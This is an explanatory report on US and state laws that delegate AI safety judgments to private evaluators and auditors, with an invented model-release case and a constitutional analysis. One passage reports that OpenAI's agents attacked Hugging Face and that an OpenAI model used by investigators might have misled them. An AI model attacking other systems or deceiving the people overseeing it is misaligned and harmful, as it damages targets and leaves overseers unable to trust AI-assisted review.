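# Delegating AI safety judgments to private evaluators and vendors: legal limits and safeguards

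## What is delegated when outside firms judge AI safety

Delegating an AI safety judgment means letting a private body decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, or whether a particular person may use it for a particular purpose. Other fields made similar arrangements long before AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) includes private firms that certify medical devices and credit rating agencies among its precedents.

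In AI, the practice grew out of voluntary agreements between developers and evaluators. Evaluators are outside bodies that test an AI system or audit its developer and report a judgment on safety or compliance. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Legislators now want to give such work a legal basis. US bills and statutes call a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to assess AI risk an independent verification organization (IVO). According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), California has enacted a framework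 for IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to submit to them.

### Three functions

Someone has to write the safety criteria, judge the AI system against them, and act on the result. One body may do all three or several may share the work, and a law can delegate one function without delegating the others.

Criteria define what counts as "safe enough". *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard that requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Each figure sets a tradeoff between safety and usefulness, and a government-authorised body chose both. Hadfield and Clark observe that Western governments have mostly relied on standards organisations outside government to set such details.

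Judging means applying the criteria to one system and reporting the result. It involves more discretion than a pass mark suggests, because the evaluator may have to choose the questions, what counts as a refusal, and how hard to attack the safeguards in adversarial testing (red-teaming). Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated version of the system, in a stated setting and with stated exclusions, so an updated model would need a new assessment.

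Acting covers whatever follows, such as releasing the model, holding it back, fining the developer or going to court. It also covers runtime controls, which are the filters, monitors and identity checks that allow, block or flag use while a system is operating. A runtime control can block a user before any person reviews the case.

American proposals from 2026 divide the three functions differently. Fathom, a nonprofit that has spent two years promoting IVOs, compared three of them: the Great American AI Act (a discussion draft from two members of the House of Representatives), Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's framework. All three include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce. The table is based on Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

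| | House draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | CAISI sets the safety outcomes | CAISI sets the safety outcomes | CAISI sets only the audit method |
| Judging the system | IVOs that CAISI licenses | Qualified independent evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | An auditor that the developer retains |
| Acting on the judgment | Attorneys general ask a court for an order or penalties | Government can block or deter release | Government has an advisory role |

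Fathom, which has its own model to defend, ranks OpenAI's version weakest on the separation of builder, tester and standard-setter.

### The parties and who hires them

The developer builds the model. A standards body, usually private, drafts technical criteria. The evaluator tests the model, and a vendor supplies or operates runtime controls under a contract with the developer or with a business that deploys the model. A public authority may license the evaluator, supervise it, enforce its findings, or do none of these. The evaluator's and vendor's decisions also affect people who typically neither hire them nor sign a contract with them: users whom a filter blocks, rival developers who need the same approval, and the public, who would suffer if a dangerous model got through.

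Most evaluation contracts are currently made with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues write that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, adds that developers also decide who gets access to a model and in what form. An evaluator with too little access cannot do a rigorous audit, regardless of who pays. Under the House draft, a developer would still hire its own evaluator but would have to choose one licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

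The alternative is for public authorities to appoint the experts. Since June 2026 the European Union has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under its AI Act, and an alert from the panel can trigger the European Commission's powers of investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### An invented release

Suppose that a developer, Marlow, wants to release a model called Petrel. A statute forbids the release of any model that would materially help a non-expert to make a biological weapon, and leaves the detail to others. (Marlow, Petrel, the statute and everyone else in this story are imaginary.)

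The responsible agency asks a private standards body for a test. The body's committee has eleven members, two of them Marlow engineers. The committee chooses 400 dangerous and 600 harmless questions about biology and borrows the Chinese thresholds, which no legislator voted on: a model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the dangerous questions and at most 5 percent of the harmless ones. A passing model may therefore answer up to 20 dangerous questions and refuse up to 30 harmless ones.

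Marlow hires a licensed evaluator, Tarn. Petrel refuses 384 of the dangerous questions, or 96 percent, and wrongly refuses 24 of the harmless ones, or 4 percent. In 12 of the 384 refusals, however, Petrel declines to answer and then names the textbook chapter that holds the answer. Tarn counts these as refusals. Had it counted them as answers, the score would have been 372, or 93 percent, and Petrel would have failed. A month earlier, Tarn had counted the same kind of response against a smaller developer, Osier, whose model is still off the market.

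Under the statute, a certificate from Tarn is enough for release. The agency receives a copy and files it. Tarn's one condition is that questions about pathogens must pass through a filter, which Marlow buys from a runtime vendor, Gatewell. In the second week, the filter blocks a vaccine researcher at a small university and suspends her account. She writes to Marlow, and its support staff refer her to Gatewell, which has a contract with Marlow but not with her.

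Gatewell chose the risk score at which its filter blocks a question. The filter then scored her question and blocked her access. Gatewell, a vendor that the statute never mentions, now performs all three functions.

### Why the law cares who decides

Tarn's decision about Petrel and the filter's decision about the researcher may have been correct. Even a correct decision can be challenged legally because of who made it or how it was made.

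Accountability means that voters can use elections to replace the people who made a decision or the people with power to overrule them. Nobody can vote out the committee that chose 95 percent. If the agency could reject the committee's figure, voters would have some indirect control over it. Hadfield and Clark call the lack of any such control a "democratic deficit". Their example is a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, a private body, that offers statistical measures of bias in AI. They point out that elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries, who are ultimately subject to democratic oversight, decide what counts as discrimination.

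Impartiality means that whoever decides has no stake in which party comes out ahead. It matters most to competitors. Tarn earns fees from Marlow and would like to earn more, and its testers may own shares in Marlow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold equity in the leading developers. Osier therefore has reason to wonder whether the half-refusals counted against it because of such financial interests. A biased evaluator can do harm by going easy on a client or by keeping the client's rival out of the market, and a regulator that looks only for leniency will miss the second. Kalkar and colleagues set a wide standard, under which neither money, institutional incentives nor ideological commitments should determine what the evaluator looks at or reports.

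Reviewability means that a person harmed by a decision can learn the reasons for it and contest them before a different decision-maker who can change the result. Osier would want to see how Tarn scored both models, and the researcher would want her account back. Kalkar and colleagues outline a procedure for companies, with a fixed opportunity to answer the findings, retesting after any correction, a panel of other IVOs for technical disputes, and an arbitration authority whose rulings bind both sides. The procedure is designed for disputes between a company and its evaluator, so Osier could use it but the researcher could not.

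### The case for delegation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, first circulated their proposal for "regulatory markets" in 2019. They start from the premise that governments lack the technical capacity to turn broad legal aims into workable requirements for AI, while industry has that capacity but lacks democratic authority.

In the market that Hadfield and Clark propose, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to work out how to reach it. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators and may switch to another. The private regulator writes the technical requirements, monitors the company and, where the government authorises this, collects fines. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or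 revoke their licences.

Their worked example is close to Petrel's case. A government wants assurance that AI models will not help terrorists make biological weapons, so it requires developers to hire licensed red-teaming firms. A group of experts inside the licensing agency decides which firms qualify, on the general principle that a firm's testing must warrant "high confidence" that a model will not give such help. The experts must also work out what "high confidence" requires, case by case at first and perhaps later with numbers.

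Supporters rely heavily on the argument that expertise is scarce. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can outbid industry for engineers, and add that engineers on a public payroll would have little incentive to invent new methods of oversight. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, which the House draft would raise to $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. By comparison, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, into building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

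The sponsors themselves emphasise speed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" because they are private organisations. Representative Jay Obernolte, the draft's other sponsor, wants regulation to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues against detailed legislation: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He wants the law to set the required result and let licensed verifiers improve their methods as the science advances.

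In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to hold quality constant. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's cheating, and the government has perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers who opt in to oversight by a private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball wants several such bodies so that different approaches can be tested against each other. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, was seeking state bills along these lines in late 2025.

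Supporters disagree about how much to rely on competition. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. Fathom now says that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better.

### The worry about whom evaluators serve

Opponents of developer-paid evaluation fear that evaluators will serve the companies they assess. A developer that can choose its evaluator will favour a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with banks taking their securities from one credit rating agency to the next before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the private regulators in their own scheme might help companies cheat on the government's goals. Their response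 depends on governments being willing to pay for supervision and revoke licences.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says evaluators must at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

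Developers can also influence evaluations by shaping the criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that such thresholds let developers set the agenda and leave out the more common harms of AI in use. An evaluator could apply that test honestly and still assess only the risks the developer chose. Shared background may have a similar effect, because the pool of qualified people is small and many evaluators move in the same professional circles as the staff they assess.

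An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models. When it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web. METR's investigators used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between the agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model they used had misled them.

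## Working out what legal force the private judgment has

The consequences of a refusal are a better test of the legal force of an evaluator's judgment than the name of the document it issues. Refusing to approve a model may have no consequences for the developer, or it may keep the model off the market. The document's name is a poor guide because a "certificate" can have no legal effect, while an agency may follow every "recommendation" it receives.

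### A ladder of legal force

A private judgment can be anything from advice to a binding order. About halfway between the two is the safe harbour, which gives a developer legal protection if it obtains a favourable assessment or follows a set procedure.

| Legal force | What happens to the developer if the evaluator says no | US examples, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to act | METR's risk assessments; voluntary pre-release testing by CAISI |
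| Voluntary seal | It cannot display the seal but may release the model | Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI |
| Evidence of reasonable care, or safe harbour | It may release the model but has a weaker defence if someone sues | California's SB 813, in a weak form |
| Mandatory audit without a pass mark | It may release the model but must disclose the finding, and may pay a penalty for the breach that the auditor found | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028; proposed in both federal texts |
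| Certificate required before release | It cannot release the model | None for frontier models |
| Binding order | It must stop or change what it is doing | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act, where the Commerce Secretary gives the order |

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor without requiring it to satisfy the auditor. Newspaper reports of "mandatory audits" rarely make this clear, but readers can check the statute's penalty clause. If the clause punishes only a failure to hire the auditor or publish the report, the developer faces no penalty under it for an unfavorable audit.

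The effect of a refusal also depends on how many evaluators are licensed. In the invented case of Petrel, the statute made a licensed evaluator's certificate enough for release, and Tarn's scoring kept Osier's model off the market. Tarn's refusal amounts to a ban if it holds the only licence, but it means only a second fee and some delay if Osier can take the same model to another licensed evaluator next week.

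The legal force of a private finding also depends on who acts next. If an official must decide whether to follow it, the evaluator has formally only given advice. But an official who lacks the staff or time to check the findings may follow every one.

### Voluntary testing and California's two laws

The pre-release tests that METR and CAISI run with developers' agreement are advisory. If the testers conclude that a model is dangerous, no federal statute stops the developer from releasing it anyway. Virginia's 2026 law requires a study but does not license anyone, and Connecticut has so far chosen a pilot.

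California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

The final text and earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) give California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs and for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Once designated, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, because the Act expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state. The agency must also post a notice that its criteria are not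 an endorsement of any model.

Earlier drafts gave developers much more protection. At first, certification by a private body would have been an affirmative defence, which a developer could raise to defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators then dropped the presumption. Under the remaining clause, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

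That clause depends on whether someone performed the audit, regardless of the result, and it is not a safe harbour. A developer with a clean report can show it to the jury as a sign of care. An injured person who obtains a bad report could presumably use it to argue that the developer had fair warning. Under SB 813, a bad report may therefore hurt a developer most in court, perhaps years later.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The auditor must give its client a signed report listing the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and anything within the audit's scope it could not assess. The Act does not require the client to fix the deficiencies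 or publish the report.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General. For accountants and accounting firms in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. Auditors must register to sell audits, but a developer that fails an audit may carry on as before unless some other law applies.

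### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois was the first state to make large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it identifies and controls catastrophic risks. Every year it must hire a third party to report on whether it has "substantially complied" with these duties.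 The developer must choose an auditor with demonstrated competence, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Illinois does not license the auditors.

Suppose Marlow is large enough for the Illinois law to apply, and promises in its framework to get an outside biology test before every release, including updates. Marlow then releases an update to Petrel without the test, and the auditor reports a material deviation. The update stays on sale, but within 30 days Marlow must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

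The Attorney General may then sue, because the Act separately penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is under 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Nobody else can sue under the Act, although it leaves other legal remedies in place.

If Marlow's framework had promised biology tests only for wholly new models, the same untested update would not have been a deviation. The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer decides what to promise on each. An Illinois auditor therefore checks whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, and the developer can make that easier by promising less.

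### The federal proposals

Two federal texts would add a judgment on whether the promises are good enough. The earlier is the House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from June 2026. It would require every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to retain a CAISI-licensed IVO. The IVO would check that the developer follows its framework and assess whether the framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which is the source for these details, describes no power for the IVO to stop a release. The IVO would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the US Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who had opted in. For three years, the draft would also block state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

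The sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework and introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI, would write the rules and license the IVOs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also replaces the single revenue threshold with three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it.

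| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
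| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a tier. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $1 billion would need the yearly audit but not the IVO. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would narrow coverage, but could not lower them without a new statute.

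The yearly audit closely resembles the Illinois one. The auditor needs no licence and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The penalties are heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate one.

#### Continuing assessment by an IVO

The licensed IVO would have the harder task of estimating how much good a model will do as well as how much harm. Under the bill, mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon. Two honest evaluators could agree about the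 danger and still reach opposite verdicts because one expected the model to bring greater medical benefits.

An applicant for a licence would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, among other things, the methods became obsolete or models that the IVO had verified turned out to fall short. In the second case, the IVO could avoid revocation by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so an IVO with doubts would have good reason to put them in writing.

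The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. After an unfavourable report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

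The developer could still sell the model. The penalty clause covers failure to retain an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its reports, as well as material misrepresentations to the government. It does not mention a developer that responds on time but declines to make the recommended changes. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a future Under Secretary might read that phrase as covering developers. As written, however, the bill requires a developer to undergo an IVO's audit but not to pass it.

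The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to comply from the day the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence, so the duty would never begin if no IVO qualified.

#### From a warning to an emergency order

If the IVO decides that a model's shortcomings pose an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary may also refuse to act, or act without a referral.

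If the Secretary did act against Petrel, the timetable would run roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on Marlow. Marlow first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger is too close for that.
2. Marlow has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
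3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep Petrel off the market, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a fresh finding on current facts each time.

Marlow could lose 135 days of sales before the Secretary had to reconsider the final order's finding, although it could apply for the order to be lifted sooner. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until a final order followed. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

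Because the Secretary, a public official, gives the order, the IVO's referral is advice to government, though whether this arrangement satisfies the Constitution is a separate question. The advice could carry great weight in practice. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment if the Department has published methods for one, but a provisional order needs no such assessment. For the first 45 days, an IVO's referral might therefore be most of the Secretary's evidence.

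#### Status in December 2026

Neither federal text is law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees cleared over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. A bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

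If Congress did pass the FRONTIER Act, it would probably preempt Illinois's audit requirement. The bill would bar states, with no three-year limit, from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* lists the Illinois law among the targets of this clause. California's new laws might be more likely to survive, since they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire one. Illinois's emergency management agency is to designate any federal rules that are equivalent or stricter, and a developer may choose to comply with those instead of the state's.

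### Objections from business, and support from developers

Business groups have objected mainly that AI auditing is not ready to be given legal force. According to a Citizen Portal summary of a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying that auditors lacked objective standards. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, has opposed mandatory third-party audits, arguing that the standards for auditing AI are immature.

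AB 1405 partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The objection is weaker against Illinois's audit, because much of that audit compares a company's conduct with a document the company wrote. It is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's continuing assessment, because there is no accepted method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe, and licensing an IVO would not provide one.

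The leading developers have been more receptive than the trade groups. Anthropic's and OpenAI's federal frameworks both include outside evaluation, and developers supported Illinois's SB 315, under which no auditor can stop a release. Legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, according to Capitol News Illinois. They also delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028 and barred private lawsuits under the Act. The bill then passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

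### How a voluntary judgment becomes binding

A voluntary judgment becomes binding when someone with power over the developer insists on it, so trade groups that defeat a mandate in the legislature may still face it elsewhere.

A single clause in an insurance policy can make a private evaluator's judgment binding in practice. Suppose a developer's insurer will cover a new AI system only with a favourable report from an evaluator on the insurer's list, and the developer's lenders will not let it trade without insurance. An unfavourable report then stops the release as effectively as a statute would. The developer cannot appeal to any agency, because no agency made the decision. A private insurer's requirement also raises different constitutional questions from a legislature's.

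Courts could also push developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), though more slowly. American courts generally treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though not as proof. If most large developers come to hire IVOs, a developer that does not will have to explain why to a jury after an accident. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards, but an injured person could still argue that a careful company would have bought the audit its competitors bought. After one or two large verdicts, company lawyers would probably treat the audit as compulsory.

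Public buyers can make an evaluation binding without a law on AI safety. California already requires AI vendors that seek state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, as StateScoop noted. A state department could also require a favourable report from an IVO as a condition of tender. SB 813 would still be voluntary, since a company can decline to sell to the state, but a vendor that depends on government contracts would have little real choice. The FRONTIER Act would not prevent this, because it preserves the states' power to set rules for their own purchases.

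Developers can also bind themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' record of AB 1405. Suppose Marlow's framework includes the sentence "we will not release a model that our outside evaluator considers unsafe". Tarn's advice then becomes a condition of release, and Marlow would break the law by ignoring it. Anyone assessing an evaluator's power therefore has to read the developer's framework, insurance policies and largest contracts as well as the statute.

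## Checking a federal scheme against the private nondelegation doctrine

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would sign any order that takes a model off the market, and a private IVO would supply the warning. Whether Congress may divide the work this way depends mainly on the private nondelegation doctrine, the rule that a private body may hold federal power only when it is subordinate to a government agency that supervises it. The doctrine limits Congress, the President and federal agencies. It does not apply to evaluations that developers buy voluntarily, and state schemes face different limits.

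Judges do not recite a checklist, but their decisions turn on four questions, which are easiest to take in this order:

1. Is the body private, or does the Constitution treat it as part of the government?
2. Is its power governmental, such as making a binding rule, punishing someone or compelling evidence?
3. Can an agency reject or change the result, including because it disagrees with the policy?
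4. Does the result take effect before the agency has acted?

If a private body exercises governmental power, the scheme is safest when the agency can change any result and the regulated company faces no consequences until the agency has decided.

### Five Supreme Court cases

In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), a Brooklyn poultry business challenged its conviction for breaking an industry code. Trade groups proposed such codes and the President could approve them. The government argued that industry's part in the drafting made up for the breadth of the President's discretion, but the Court disagreed and refused to enforce the law. The Sixth Circuit concluded in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) that the trade groups were only advisers, because the President could do as he liked with their proposals. The law violated the *public* nondelegation doctrine because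 Congress had not given the President an intelligible principle to follow, and private expertise cannot make up for that. A law telling an agency to approve whatever safety code the AI industry thinks fit would probably fail for the same reason, even if officials reviewed the code closely.

A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.*, the Court struck down a statutory arrangement that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on maximum hours and minimum wages that bound every other producer. No official could refuse the terms. The Court especially objected that the people setting the terms were competitors of those who had to obey them.

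In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), by contrast, the Court upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture require federal inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. It did so because Congress had written the inspection rule itself and the growers could only accept or decline it. Private parties may therefore decide whether a federal duty takes effect if they have no control over its content.

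After *Carter Coal*, Congress gave a federal commission the power to set coal prices. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but the commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had the final say on prices.

The most recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what each company owes. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation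 Doctrine* (2026), the Court answered that it was enough if a private recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

The Court also had other reasons for finding the company subordinate. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can review its actions afresh, and the company must follow the FCC's rules. The Court also remarked that the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". An AI evaluator who decides whether a medical benefit outweighs a small risk of catastrophe has to exercise judgment, so the decision is a less exact precedent for AI than its broadest sentence suggests. *Sunshine Anthracite* partly makes up for this, because proposing a minimum price for coal takes judgment as well as arithmetic.

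### Telling a private body from a governmental one

A statute's label does not settle whether a body is private. The leading test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for rejecting a political billboard. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Court treated it as part of the government for purposes of free speech. It did so because Congress had created Amtrak by special law, to pursue governmental objectives, and had given the government permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

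In 2015 the Court again held that Amtrak was governmental, this time in a separation-of-powers dispute, and it considered a wider range of factors. It noted that the political branches defined Amtrak's mission, specified many of its daily operations and in practice supervised its budget. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts now weigh all such factors instead of only the three in *Lebron*.

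A typical IVO would be private under either approach. It would be an existing firm or nonprofit that chose its own directors and applied for a licence, and regulation alone does not make a company governmental. If Congress instead chartered a single national AI evaluator and let the Secretary of Commerce appoint most of its board, that body would probably be governmental. The private nondelegation doctrine would then no longer apply, but the evaluator would have to respect constitutional rights, its directors might need appointment as federal officers, and Congress would have to give it an intelligible principle to follow.

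### Horseracing rules that no agency could change

The closest modern parallel to a powerful IVO is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit company that regulates thoroughbred racing nationwide. After a run of scandals, Congress gave it this role in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) to replace a patchwork of state rules. Its board has nine members, five from outside the industry. The Authority writes the rules on doping and racetrack safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it.

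Under the original Act, the FTC published each proposed rule for comment and had to approve it if it was "consistent" with the Act and with rules already in force. The FTC could not reject a rule for being unwise policy. When people objected to the Authority's rules on which horseshoes are allowed in races, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

In November 2022, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because the Authority had the final say over policy, even though a federal agency oversaw it. Congress amended the Act within about six weeks, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *My Amicus Cert Petition in the Horseracing Case*. The amendment lets the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the law under which the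 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the brokerage industry's private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

The challengers replied that, even after the amendment, a rule the FTC disliked might bind people for months, because the FTC must still decide on a proposal within 60 days of publishing it and amending a rule afterwards takes longer. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both rejected this argument, partly because the FTC could postpone the date on which new rules take effect. They also reasoned that a possible delay in some cases could not sustain a facial challenge, which claims that a law is invalid in all its applications. The Eighth Circuit had also accepted the amended rulemaking provisions in 2024, so none of the three appeals courts to consider them has found them unlawful.

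The same defect could easily appear in an AI statute. In the invented case of Petrel, the committee's 95 percent threshold took effect directly. If the agency could have checked only whether that figure was "consistent" with the statute's ban on help with biological weapons, the committee would still in effect have chosen the threshold, because 90 or 99 percent would also have been consistent. One sentence in the statute letting the agency replace any criterion it disagrees with would fix this, since the courts in the HISA litigation agree that private rulemaking is constitutional when the agency has that power.

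### The split over enforcement

The Authority may also enforce its rules by investigating, issuing subpoenas, searching premises, imposing fines and suspensions, and suing in federal court for an injunction. It hires another private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, to do most of this in doping cases. Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge to consider the case afresh, and the FTC can then consider it afresh too. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

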